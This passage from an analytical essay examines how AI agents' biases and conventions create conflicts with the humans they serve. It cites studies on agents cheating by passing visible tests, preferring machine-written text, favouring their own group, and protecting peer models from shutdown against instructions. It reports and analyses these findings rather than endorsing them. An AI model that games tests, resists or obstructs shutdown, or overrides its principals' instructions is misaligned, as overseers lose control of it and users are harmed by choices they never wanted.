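The cheating was also less durable than a class system. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. But in another experiment, some agents saw a cheat accepted and then got a new problem in the same conversation. Of these, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. An agent that remembers all its past deals may therefore be more likely to keep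 a bad habit than one that starts afresh with each customer.

### Can principals leave the convention?

A defender of the reduction can accept all this and reply that a convention without solidarity survives only because of the principals' incentives. On this view, if Ana's agent charges humans more because doing so is profitable, we should make the practice unprofitable.

Vaid's results partly support this reply. Much of the initial cheating came from a sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a team setting without the sentence. The people in charge could have prevented much of the cheating by changing the instructions.

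But incentives are harder to change when they come from what everyone else is doing. A seller whose agent offers direct bargainers an even split loses 20 points a deal, and a direct bargainer who holds out for 50 loses 30, so anyone who abandons the convention alone takes a loss. The defender is right that incentives hold the convention in place, but no principal created those incentives or can remove them alone.

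Direct bargainers could escape the uneven split by refusing it together. Once more than 2/7 of them (about 29%) refuse to take less than 50, agents do better by offering an even split. Until the agents switch, each person who refuses loses 30 points a deal. If the agents take ten deals to adjust, that person loses 300 points and needs another 15 deals, at 20 extra points each, to recover them.

Someone who keeps accepting 30 during those ten deals loses nothing and can still ask for 50 afterwards, so everyone would prefer that others refuse. Marx thought workers faced a similar problem, and described combination as a way for them to stop competing with each other so that they could compete with their employer. The losing side may need solidarity to end a convention, even though the winning side can maintain it without solidarity.

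The 29% threshold assumes that agents calculate their best response, but language models may not do so. In the letter game, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the letter the group had rejected. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% with one model to 67% with another. A larger market might not be any easier to change. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's pull on each agent stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size.

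A regulator could make an even split the better choice for every seller by fining each demand of 70 more than 20 points. A developer whose model ran most of the agents could also retrain them, but if it acted alone, sellers might switch to a competitor whose agents still got 70. If many deals were failing, sellers might welcome a rule that bound them all. Otherwise they would share an interest in opposing it, and direct bargainers would share an interest in supporting it. Their dispute would be a conflict among humans, as the reduction predicts, but also a conflict between classes.

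Even a well-designed fine works only if principals can control what their agents do. In Vaid's networks, cheating spread although the instructions forbade it. When honest agents warned that the test was faulty, cheating stayed at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings. If Ana's agent had picked up its bias from other agents, fining her would help Ben only if she could find and remove the bias.

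## Agents whose bias costs their own principals

A fine gives sellers like Ana a reason to give up a bias that earns them money. Other biases lose money for the agent's own principal from the start. This can happen when an agent has a *misspecified objective*, a goal or disposition from its training or instructions that its principal neither wanted nor chose. Such a bias fails the benefit condition, so we can't explain it as the principal's advantage over someone else.

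The best-studied example is a preference for text written by language models. A shopping agent with this preference may pass over the better of two products because a person wrote its description.

### Two descriptions of the same product

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested for this preference with a method from research on hiring discrimination. In one classic experiment, researchers sent Swedish employers identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names, so they could attribute any difference in the replies to the names. Laurito and colleagues kept the product the same and changed who had written its description.

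The study used human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five language models then wrote their own versions. For products, the models worked from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For papers, they read the full text without its abstract and had to write one of similar length. For films, they got only the title and year, so their summaries may have contained different facts from the Wikipedia ones.

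The same five models then acted as buyers. They saw a human-written and a machine-written description of the same item and had to recommend one product, paper or film. They saw each pair twice, once in each order. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same kind of choice without knowing which descriptions were machine-written.

| Item | Machine text by | Models chose machine text | People chose machine text |
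|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues compared the models' choices with people's to separate bias from good judgment. If GPT-4 wrote better descriptions, people should have preferred them too, so they count as bias only the gap between how often models and people preferred them. For GPT-4's text, the gap is 53 percentage points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films.

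The product result is the clearest, because most people preferred the human descriptions while the models strongly preferred GPT-4's. An earlier version of the paper, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), similarly reported that GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions 87–88% of the time, while people chose them 28% of the time.

The paper-abstract result is harder to interpret, since most people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts. The 2024 version called this result inconclusive. An abstract is a sample of the paper's writing, so its style is some evidence of what the paper is like. People, unlike the models, could answer that they had no preference. In the 2024 data, leaving out those answers raises the human preference rate for GPT-4's abstracts from 60% to 65%, but for its product descriptions only from 28% to 30%.

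Six raters per dataset are too few to show what people in general prefer. In a more recent comparison, *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people clicked on machine-written advertisements 51% and human-written ones 49% of the time. If the true human rate for products were around 50%, the gap would shrink from 53 points to about 39.

*First-item bias*, the tendency to choose whichever item comes first, also affects the figures. Llama 3.1 chose the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this bias from favouring either writer, but the bias still pulls the overall rate towards 50%, which can hide a preference. Suppose a model automatically chooses the first item in 80% of cases and chooses the machine text in 90% of the rest. Its overall rate of choosing the machine text is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, so it looks almost indifferent. First-item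 bias is therefore more likely to make the models' preference look too weak than too strong.

### What the preference costs a buyer

In these experiments, both descriptions were of the same item, so a wrong choice did not harm the buyer, as it would if the products differed.

Suppose Chloe's agent is choosing between two bicycle lamps. Dora wrote the description of hers, while a language model wrote the description for a rival shop owned by Emil. Dora's lamp is worth $100 to Chloe and Emil's is worth $90. Each lamp sells for $80 and costs the shop $70. The agent chooses the machine-described lamp 88% of the time, so on average Chloe gets a lamp worth

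0.88 × $90 + 0.12 × $100 = $91.20.

An agent that always found the better lamp would get her $100.

| | Agent picks the better lamp | Agent prefers machine text | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe's value minus price | $20.00 | $11.20 | −$8.80 |
| Dora's profit | $10.00 | $1.20 | −$8.80 |
| Emil's profit | $0.00 | $8.80 | +$8.80 |

Chloe loses 44% of what she would have gained from the purchase. The claimant condition holds, because Emil ends up with more money. But Emil never instructed Chloe's agent and may not know that it favors his shop's prose. The control condition presumably fails too, since Chloe would be unlikely to keep the bias if she knew about it. Nobody paid for this result, whereas the recommendation of the $48 lock came with a commission.

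The size of the loss depends on two assumptions. The first is that an unbiased agent would recognise the better lamp. If it could only guess, Chloe would average $95, and the bias would cost her $3.80. The second is how often the machine-described lamp is the better one. If it were better half the time, the biased agent would average $95, the same as guessing. So the bias is expensive mainly when it stops an agent from using information it already has.

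The other assumption is that the 88% rate, which resembles the rate for identical products, would hold if the products differed in value by $10. There is some evidence that wording can outweigh real differences. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, studied how agents choose software tools from a directory in which each provider writes its own listing. Adding empty praise, such as "world-class", raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points for two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini.

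Wang then praised tools that could not do the job, such as an email tool limited to 3 recipients when the message had to reach 120. When the limit was a number, praise raised the rate at which nano chose the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's rate from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Wang tested praise, not machine authorship, but the result shows that a model's preference for certain wording can leave its principal with a tool that doesn't do the job.

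Agents can miss small differences even without persuasive wording. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents eight listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one listing instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time. Larger differences led to fewer mistakes, so Chloe's agent would be more likely to notice a lamp worth $50 less than one worth $10 less.

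### Do newer models still prefer machine text?

Laurito and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested five newer ones, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models ranked ten Amazon listings for each of 2,000 shopping requests. A language model then rewrote one listing for each request, and the five models ranked the ten again.

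Machine rewriting did not reliably raise a listing's rank. Listings rewritten by GPT-5 or Claude rose by just over half a place on average, but those rewritten by the older GPT-4o-mini fell with all five ranking models. When a model was asked to write like an advertisement, the listing fell nearly two places. The ranking models were told to mark down manipulative descriptions, which may explain part of that drop. In another field, *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that models judging literary style without knowing the author chose the AI text about half the time.

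We therefore shouldn't assume that a 2026 shopping agent would choose machine-described products 88% of the time. Newer models seem to respond to particular kinds of writing, some of which language models produce more often than people do.

Search systems can develop a preference like this without anyone choosing it. Developers often train them on examples of relevant and irrelevant documents. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that the relevant documents also tended to be more fluent and to use more specific words, and that machine-written text differed from human text in similar ways. Systems trained on such examples came to favour machine text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews earlier research that found a similar preference for AI-generated images and videos.

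### Other models and copies

An agent that favors machine-written text might favor all of it equally, or it might prefer text written by copies of itself. In the second case, Emil gains only when his shop uses the same model as Chloe's agent.

Laurito and colleagues' data can help separate these possibilities, because the same five models wrote the machine text and made the choices. Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt the results from their public records in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. For products, models chose machine text 78.8% of the time when they had written it themselves and 77.5% when another model had. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. An advantage of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. Żatuchin sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question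 bears on that business. Anyone can recompute the figures from the public counts.

Research on CV screening initially seems to contradict this. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models were in wide use. A model wrote a new opening summary from the rest of each CV, then chose between its summary and the original. After the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the writing, the five larger models favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means the model chose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

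But a model that favoured all machine-written text equally would produce the same gap. A choice between two machine-written summaries is a better test of whether models favour copies of themselves, and those results were weaker and mixed. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 15.5 points over Llama 3.3's and 12 points over GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When Xu and colleagues used human judgments to control for quality, none of the preferences between models was statistically significant.

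In this setting, whether a person or a model wrote a text seems to matter more than which model wrote it. Applicants who write their own CVs are at a disadvantage against those who use almost any strong model. Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations and found that CVs with a summary by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than human-written ones. The simulated candidates were equally qualified, so the employer lost nothing, but a real employer could end up interviewing a weaker candidate.

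Studies of models as judges give more support to the idea that models prefer copies of themselves. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and even Claude Opus 5, whose answers ranked best overall, did this. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) also found self-preference, except in Claude Sonnet, which marked its own texts down. But in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), where a program could check the answers, GPT-5.4 showed no overall preference for its own work.

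Bagga and colleagues' results fall in between, with a small advantage for listings rewritten by copies of the ranking model. Among the five models that both rewrote and ranked listings, a listing in a set of ten rose by an average of 0.48 places when the ranking model had rewritten it and by 0.36 when one of the other four had.

Models from the same developer may get some of the same favour. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) compared models that judge descriptions of images. Models based on Alibaba's Qwen scored each other higher than expected in 9 of 12 comparisons. The label "other model" may therefore cover both closely related models that an agent favours and competitors' models that it doesn't.

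An agent may not need a label to favour a copy of itself, because writing style can identify the copy. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger preference for outputs that the judge identified as its own. But a preference for machine text doesn't prove that a model recognises the author. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that Laurito and colleagues never told the models who had written the texts. Chloe loses the same amount whether her agent recognises a machine author or just likes the style.

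### Is this only a faulty tool?

A defender of the reduction can reply that Chloe just has a bad shopping agent and needs a better one. If a kitchen scale reads too high, we don't say it is in conflict with the cook. On this view, describing Chloe's problem as a conflict between AI and humans only causes confusion.

The reply is right that the agent needs no interests of its own to make this mistake. But it drops the claim that the bias benefits the agent's principal. The bias harms both Chloe and Dora. Emil would rather the fault stayed, so his interests conflict with theirs, but he did not cause the fault and does not control Chloe's agent.

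The comparison with a scale also works less well when many agents share the same fault. Suppose 1,000 buyers choose between Dora's and Emil's lamps. If each agent had its own quirk and half of them favoured each style, Dora and Emil would each sell about 500 lamps, and the buyers would lose $5,000 compared with always getting the better lamp. If all the agents shared the 88% preference, Emil would sell 880 lamps, Dora would sell 120, and the buyers would lose $8,800. The sellers' losses would then fall on everyone who writes their own descriptions. This is discrimination against a group and, as in the class simulation, it requires no solidarity among the agents.

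Shared errors are also easier to exploit. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that because AI buyers' biases are uniform and predictable, sellers and platforms can learn to profit from them by trial and error, without understanding or coordinating with each other. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent edit product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers. One round of edits significantly increased the product's market share in a quarter of their experiments.

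Dora can have a model write her descriptions too. If Chloe's agent then chooses the better lamp, Dora's average profit rises from $1.20 to $10, so she would pay up to $8.80 per customer for the rewriting. Laurito and colleagues call such a cost a "gate tax", because people have to pay for a language model to get fair treatment from other language models. Chloe gets her $100 lamp again, Emil loses his extra sales, and the company that sells the writing tool may collect much of Dora's profit.

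### Could the models be right about quality?

Laurito and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 version that language models might be "superhuman" shoppers, better than people at judging products. If a clear description is a sign of a careful seller, an agent that prefers clear descriptions could find better products, and its bias would benefit its principal after all.

We can work out how good a sign it would have to be. Let q be the share of cases in which the machine-described product is the better one. An agent that chooses machine-described products 88% of the time finds the better product with probability

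0.88q + 0.12(1 − q) = 0.12 + 0.76q.

The agent is right half the time if q is 50%, and about 65% of the time if q is 70%. So even if machine-described products were better 70% of the time, Chloe would do better with an agent that ignored the style and identified the better product two-thirds of the time.

Some evidence supports the reply. In Bagga and colleagues' tests, successful rewrites tended to present concrete facts in an organised way, which also helps buyers. When the researchers optimised prompts that initially asked for extreme claims, the prompts drifted towards neutral, factual prose.

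Some apparent self-preference also comes from judges that can't tell good answers from bad ones. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing answers from models of similar ability. On maths problems, the correction removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on average, but on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

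The reply is weaker for products. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) note in *Reply to Yu et al* that the human texts were real shop descriptions and research abstracts, typically written by experts, so the models were not comparing AI text with careless amateur writing. In Xu and colleagues' study, models consistently chose their own summaries even when human judges thought the human-written one was better.

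A model can also be right on average and still harm its principal when it is wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were correct. But when their own answers were worse, stronger models favoured them more often than weaker models did. An employer who trusts a strong model because of its record would be exposed to those mistakes.

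### Will buyers switch to better agents?

If the bias wastes buyers' money, competition should eliminate it. The economist Gary Becker made a similar argument about employers in *The Economics of Discrimination*. An employer who turns away productive workers out of prejudice loses money and, under perfect competition, loses out to employers who hire them. Laurito and colleagues note that discrimination can persist in later models with less perfect markets.

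Agents have improved in some ways. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o failed to choose the slightly higher-rated product 72% of the time, while GPT-4.1 failed about 15% of the time. But an update can also replace one bias with another. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row of the page to favouring those in the top row, and sellers' market shares changed substantially.

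Principals can sometimes reduce an agent's bias without replacing it. Xu and colleagues told screening models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a CV, which cut GPT-4o's bias from 82 to 61 points and Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30. Taking a majority vote between each model and two small models with little bias cut the figures to 30 and 23. But general instructions may not be enough. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that telling models to be "neutral and unbiased" made no difference in five of six experiments and only a slight one in the sixth. A majority vote would also fail if most of the models shared the bias.

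All these remedies require the principal to know there is a problem. As with the lock, Chloe may never learn what Dora was selling, and since the lamp she bought works, she may not suspect that anything is wrong.

She could try two agents and compare the results, but that would take a long time. Suppose the value she gets from purchases varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of $30. To have an 80% chance of detecting an $8.80 difference at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about

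2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² ÷ 8.80² ≈ 182

purchases with each agent. A large company might make that many purchases in a day, but Chloe might need years, and the agents would have changed long before she finished.

Even a large company may lack the right data. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the *selective labels problem*, in which the data for evaluating a decision system come from decisions already made under that system. An employer can see how the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. A human reviewer may not help much either. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences almost exactly.

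An independent tester could find the bias much faster by giving an agent the same two products and swapping their descriptions. If the agent changes its choice, the wording caused the change. Directories and shops could also make the wording matter less. When Wang listed tools' limits in separate fields and removed the sales text, nano's share of correct choices on numerical limits rose from 49% to 88%.

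Public test results would give buyers a reason to switch agents only if a better agent existed. Żatuchin found that all five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, so switching among them would not have helped Chloe much. Some developer would have to fix the bias first. In the lamp example, a fix that buyers could see would be worth up to $8.80 per purchase to them, which gives developers a strong incentive to make one. If buyers can't see the difference, that incentive disappears, and a developer that also sells writing tools to people like Dora has a reason to leave the bias in place.

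## Agents that favour other AI systems over people

Buyers would pay to remove a bias that wastes their money. But an agent can also have a bias that its principal would reject even though it costs her nothing.

Suppose Ana has one bicycle left to sell. Ben and an AI agent acting for Chloe each offer $150 at almost the same time, and Ana's agent sells to Chloe's agent because it prefers to deal with AI systems. Ana gets $150 either way, but she would have wanted Ben to have the bicycle because he is her neighbour. The bicycle is worth $200 to each buyer, so Chloe gets a $50 gain that Ben would otherwise have had. The control condition fails, because Ana didn't choose her agent's preference and would reject it if she knew. She can't detect it from her sales records, since the price is the same either way.

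If agents do have such a preference, it should be easiest to find in ties like this one, where following it costs nothing.

### Favouring a group that means nothing

Psychologists create similar situations with the *minimal-group task*, which Henri Tajfel made famous in 1970. The experimenter assigns people to meaningless groups and asks them to divide rewards between two other people. Participants often favour their own group, although they gain nothing directly by doing so.

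Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, gave this task to 64 agents, all running on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini. Each agent played a pupil at the same school. In the first version, the researchers randomly split the agents into two equal groups, A and B. In the second, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group was all human.

In each trial, an agent divided points between two other pupils by choosing one of 13 columns. It knew only which group each pupil belonged to. When the pupils came from different groups, column 1 was the best for the agent's groupmate, column 13 was the best for the outsider, and column 7 gave both the same. For each point the groupmate gained, the outsider lost about two points, one point or half a point, depending on which of three schemes was used. The table shows the points for the groupmate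 and the outsider, followed by the average column agents chose.

| Scheme | Column 1 | Column 7 | Average choice, two groups of agents | Average choice, other group human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double penalty | 12, −21 | 0, 0 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal penalty | 18, 6 | 12, 12 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half penalty | 19, −14 | −2, −2 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When there were two groups of agents, the agents clearly favoured their own group. Under the equal penalty, their average of 4.17 corresponds to about 14.8 points for groupmates and 9.2 for outsiders. When both pupils belonged to the same group, the averages stayed close to 7. The bias also grew as the agents made more decisions and stored their reflections on earlier ones.

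One agent chose column 7 for two groupmates and again for two outsiders, citing fairness both times. But for a groupmate and an outsider, it chose column 1, which gave the groupmate 19 points and took 14 from the outsider, and explained that it wanted to support its own group.

The half-penalty result is harder to interpret than the others because column 1 totals 5 points and column 7 totals −4, so an agent might choose column 1 partly for its higher total. But under the double penalty, column 1 totals −9, and agents still leaned towards their own group. Swapping the two rows of the equal-penalty scheme moved the agents' choices to the other end, so they weren't just picking low-numbered columns.

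The agents may also have favoured groupmates in the hope of being favoured in return, since the prompt told them that their own final outcome depended on how others allocated points to them. Yet this motive should have been just as strong when the other group was human. In that version the bias vanished, and choices between a groupmate and a human did not differ significantly from choices between two members of the same group.

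These results hardly support the paper's title. The biased agents favoured Group A over Group B, and nothing in their role as pupils marked either group as AI. When one group was agents and the other was humans, the agents treated both alike, so labelling people as "human" seems to have protected them from the bias.

That protection depended on the agents believing the label. When Wang and colleagues tampered with the agents to make them doubt that the other pupils were human, the bias returned. In the strongest version, the averages fell to 6.02, 2.88 and 2.22, and a safeguard the researchers tested brought them back close to 7. All the evidence about doubt comes from tampered-with agents, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary agents would have such doubts. But Ana's agent can't see Ben, so if many bots in the market claimed to be people, it might reasonably doubt that he is human,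 and he could lose whatever protection the label gives him.

GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024. As in other experiments of this kind, the agents lost nothing by favouring a group, so the results are a better guide to ties like Ana's than to ordinary sales.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

A betting experiment comes closer to measuring what a principal could lose. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) showed eight models ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers. One of the two had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Each model then bet on which would do better next.

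The algorithm was a better predictor than the human in half the trials, so a good bettor would have chosen it half the time. The models chose it about 70% of the time when the predictions concerned students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. When Bo and colleagues described both predictors as algorithms, the models showed no such preference, which suggests that the labels caused it. One small model always bet on the algorithm in the reoffending task. The better predictor in each trial was right 90% of the time and the worse one 50%, so a principal who followed this model's bets would get correct predictions 70% of the time instead of 90%.

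Few principals would knowingly accept that, so the control condition fails along with the benefit condition. Asking the models about their attitudes wouldn't have exposed the problem, because when Bo and colleagues asked how much they trusted each kind of predictor, all eight rated humans higher on average.

Those results date from mid-2024. In January 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with six newer models from the GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 families. These models mostly bet on the better predictor. They still slightly preferred algorithms, but the preference was only borderline statistically significant. Chloe's agent is also quite different from an algorithm that predicts exam results, and in the original ratings the models trusted an "LLM agent" less than a plain "algorithm".

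*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports an earlier result that seems more direct. It used GPT-4o's choices to estimate how the model traded one good against another, and found that GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. But the same method found that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. That ranking is weak evidence that GPT-4o has a special loyalty to Pakistan, and the result about AI agents is equally weak evidence that it is loyal to AI.

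Copies may be a separate case. In a *public goods game*, each player decides how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone, so a player can gain by letting others contribute. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four models play the game repeatedly. They told the models that they were playing against either another AI agent or themselves, and this changed how much the models cooperated. Long and Teplica warn that such discrimination could raise or lower cooperation between agents for no obvious reason. If Ana's agent became more or less generous on learning that Chloe's agent was a copy, Ana would not have chosen that either.

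### Protecting other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reported behaviour that looks more like solidarity: models acted to protect other models from being shut down, even when doing so conflicted with their assigned goal. All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this without being told to. They protected even models that had been uncooperative, but protected cooperative ones more, at rates of up to 99%.

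To tell whether this is favour towards AI, we need to know what the models would do for a human in the same position. An independent replication confirmed the basic finding with five of the models and then, with four models, replaced the AI peer with a human employee who might be fired. There was no significant difference in how the models treated the two.

The comparison could have missed a moderate difference. If each condition had 50 runs and a rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about 20 percentage points. But a strong loyalty to AI should have appeared in at least some of the models, and none showed it. The behaviour looks more like a general reluctance to harm a partner than favour towards AI.

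The replication also tested models of five sizes from one family, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters. The larger models generally protected their peers less, though the decline was not steady. This counts against the idea that models develop loyalty to one another as they become more capable. However, the larger models may also have been better at recognising a test and behaved accordingly.

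In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave four models decisions about shutdown. Some overrode their instructions, some refused on ethical grounds and some complied fully.

A reluctance to harm partners still breaks the control condition. A company that asks an agent for an honest assessment of another agent doesn't want it to protect that agent, and wouldn't want it to protect a human employee either. But an agent that protects both equally is disobeying the company rather than discriminating between AI systems and people.

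It could still lead to unequal prices. Suppose Ana's agent gives a $10 discount to anyone it has dealt with before, human or AI. Suppose also that 60% of its AI customers are repeat customers but only 5% of its human customers are, because a few companies' agents buy from it constantly. AI customers then get an average discount of $6, and humans get $0.50. People like Ben pay more on average, although Ana never asked for these discounts and her agent doesn't consider whether a customer is human.

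### What could explain the behaviour?

The researchers don't claim to have found solidarity among the models. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes Yujin Potter, one of the paper's authors, as saying that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and does not imply an intrinsic motive. Kahn's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune her team did not know why the models behaved this way.

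Models may have learned this behaviour from human writing, which is full of loyalty to teams, classes and nations. Wang and colleagues explain their agents' bias this way, and the explanation is consistent with the bias appearing even between arbitrary groups such as A and B. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) looks for in-group favouritism, a human bias, in agents with assigned personas, and warns that agents with similar personas could reinforce one another's false beliefs.

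But if models copied human loyalty and also counted themselves as AI, they should favour other AI systems. *ABHBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested something close to this with 12 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each model was told that it was an android on a footbridge and could save a human worker from a runaway trolley only by pushing an identical android in front of it. The models pushed the android in 94% to 100% of runs, so any loyalty they had copied did not lead them to put another android ahead of a human life.

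Training to avoid harm could also have spread further than developers intended, so that a model treats shutting down a program or failing a colleague as harm it should prevent. This would explain why models protected humans and AI systems about equally. It also fits the results of another of Li and colleagues' scenarios, in which a man offers information that could prevent harm to humans if the model shoots his android assistant. Seven of the 12 models refused more often than not. The same models had readily pushed an android to save a worker, so they did not value androids above people. They may have objected to violence on demand, or doubted that the information justified the shooting.

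Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour supports the same conclusion. According to Kahn, it openly refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, calling them unethical, and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. Kahn notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes a commitment to try to preserve the weights of retired models, which might have suggested to the model that deletion is serious.

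Excessive harm avoidance can't explain everything, however, because an agent with that trait would not take 14 points from an outsider to reward a groupmate. The replication also included tests of one small open model during its later training. The total rate of protective behaviour hardly changed between the end of an early stage and the finished model, so the later stages, at least, did not create that behaviour.

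Unclear instructions are a simpler possible explanation. Wang and colleagues' agents had to divide points without instructions on what made a division good. The group labels were nearly the only information they had, so they may have assumed the labels were supposed to matter. Ana's agent is in the same position when two offers tie, because "get the best price" doesn't determine which one to choose.

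Kahn reports that Google DeepMind traced earlier findings, in which models schemed to avoid their own shutdown, largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. The behaviour almost disappeared without such language. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. That rules out one flaw in the instructions, but it doesn't show that the models understood exactly what their principals wanted.

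Finally, the models may be playing a role. A pupil who favours a classmate is behaving as a pupil in a story might, and Axios reports that critics suggest models in the shutdown experiments recognised that the situation was artificial. The hostile characters in Moltbook's manifestos need not reflect hostile models either, because people could write the posts themselves or tell agents what to post.

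Li and colleagues partly tested whether playing an android makes models loyal to androids. They rewrote the shooting scenario and its variants so that seven models judged an android's choice as observers instead of making it as androids. If the role created loyalty, the models should have been more willing to shoot as observers. After correction for the number of tests, the shooting rate changed significantly in 13 of 35 comparisons, rising in five and falling in eight. Gemma 3's rate rose from 38% to 92% in the basic scenario, while o3's fell from 87% to 50%. The role affected the models' choices, but it didn't reliably make them side with androids.

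No single explanation fits all the experiments. Copied group habits best fit the pupils' behaviour, and a general reluctance to harm partners best fits the shutdown findings. A lasting aim to help AI systems fits neither, because the models did not treat AI peers significantly better than humans.

### Which explanations involve a class interest?

Class interest can mean solidarity, common benefit or common treatment. The table lists possible explanations for why an agent favours AI counterparts and shows which kind of class interest each would involve if correct. It also includes harm avoidance because that can produce a similar pattern without any preference for AI counterparts.

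| Explanation | What the agent responds to | Class interest |
|---|---|---|
| Copied group habits | Any group it takes to be its own | Common treatment, or solidarity if it aims at the group's gain |
| Excessive harm avoidance | Possible harm to anyone | None |
| Unclear instructions | Labels that seem relevant | Common treatment |
| Role-play | The character's loyalties | Solidarity, for as long as the role lasts |
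| A lasting aim to help AI | Whether the counterpart is an AI | Solidarity |

The table omits common benefit because it doesn't depend on why an agent acts. When Ana's agent favours Chloe's agent, the $50 goes to Chloe, and people who delegate to agents share the benefit of such a preference. AI systems would share it only if they had their own stakes in these deals. A model that avoids shutdown is a harder case, because staying in operation might be good for it if it has welfare at all.

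An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by changing the offers. Suppose Ben offered $155 and Chloe's agent still offered $150. An agent that used the label only to break ties would now sell to Ben. If it still sold to Chloe's agent, the experimenter could tell it to take the highest offer regardless of who made it. A preference that survived both changes would be much better evidence of a lasting aim to help AI, and would cost Ana $5 a sale. But a habit of favouring its own group could also survive the higher offer, so the experimenter would have to give the agent a different group to belong to and see whether it favoured that group instead.

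### A defect that someone must answer for

A defender of the reduction can reply that an agent with an unwanted loyalty is a defective product. Ana paid for an agent that would follow her wishes, and its developer sold her one that didn't. The developer should repair it and perhaps compensate the people it harmed. On this view, the dispute is between the developer and those people, so it is still a conflict among humans.

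The developer may well be answerable, but if it charges Ana a flat fee, it gains nothing from the bias. Suppose it pays Ben $50 to compensate him for losing the bicycle. The table compares each person's position with what it would have been if Ben had got the bicycle.

| | Effect of the bias | After compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $0 | $0 |
| Ben | −$50 | $0 |
| Chloe | +$50 | +$50 |
| Developer | $0 | −$50 |

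The developer is answerable but ends up worse off. The claimant condition holds, but Chloe, who gains, is not answerable because, like Emil with his lamps, she neither caused the bias nor controls the biased agent.

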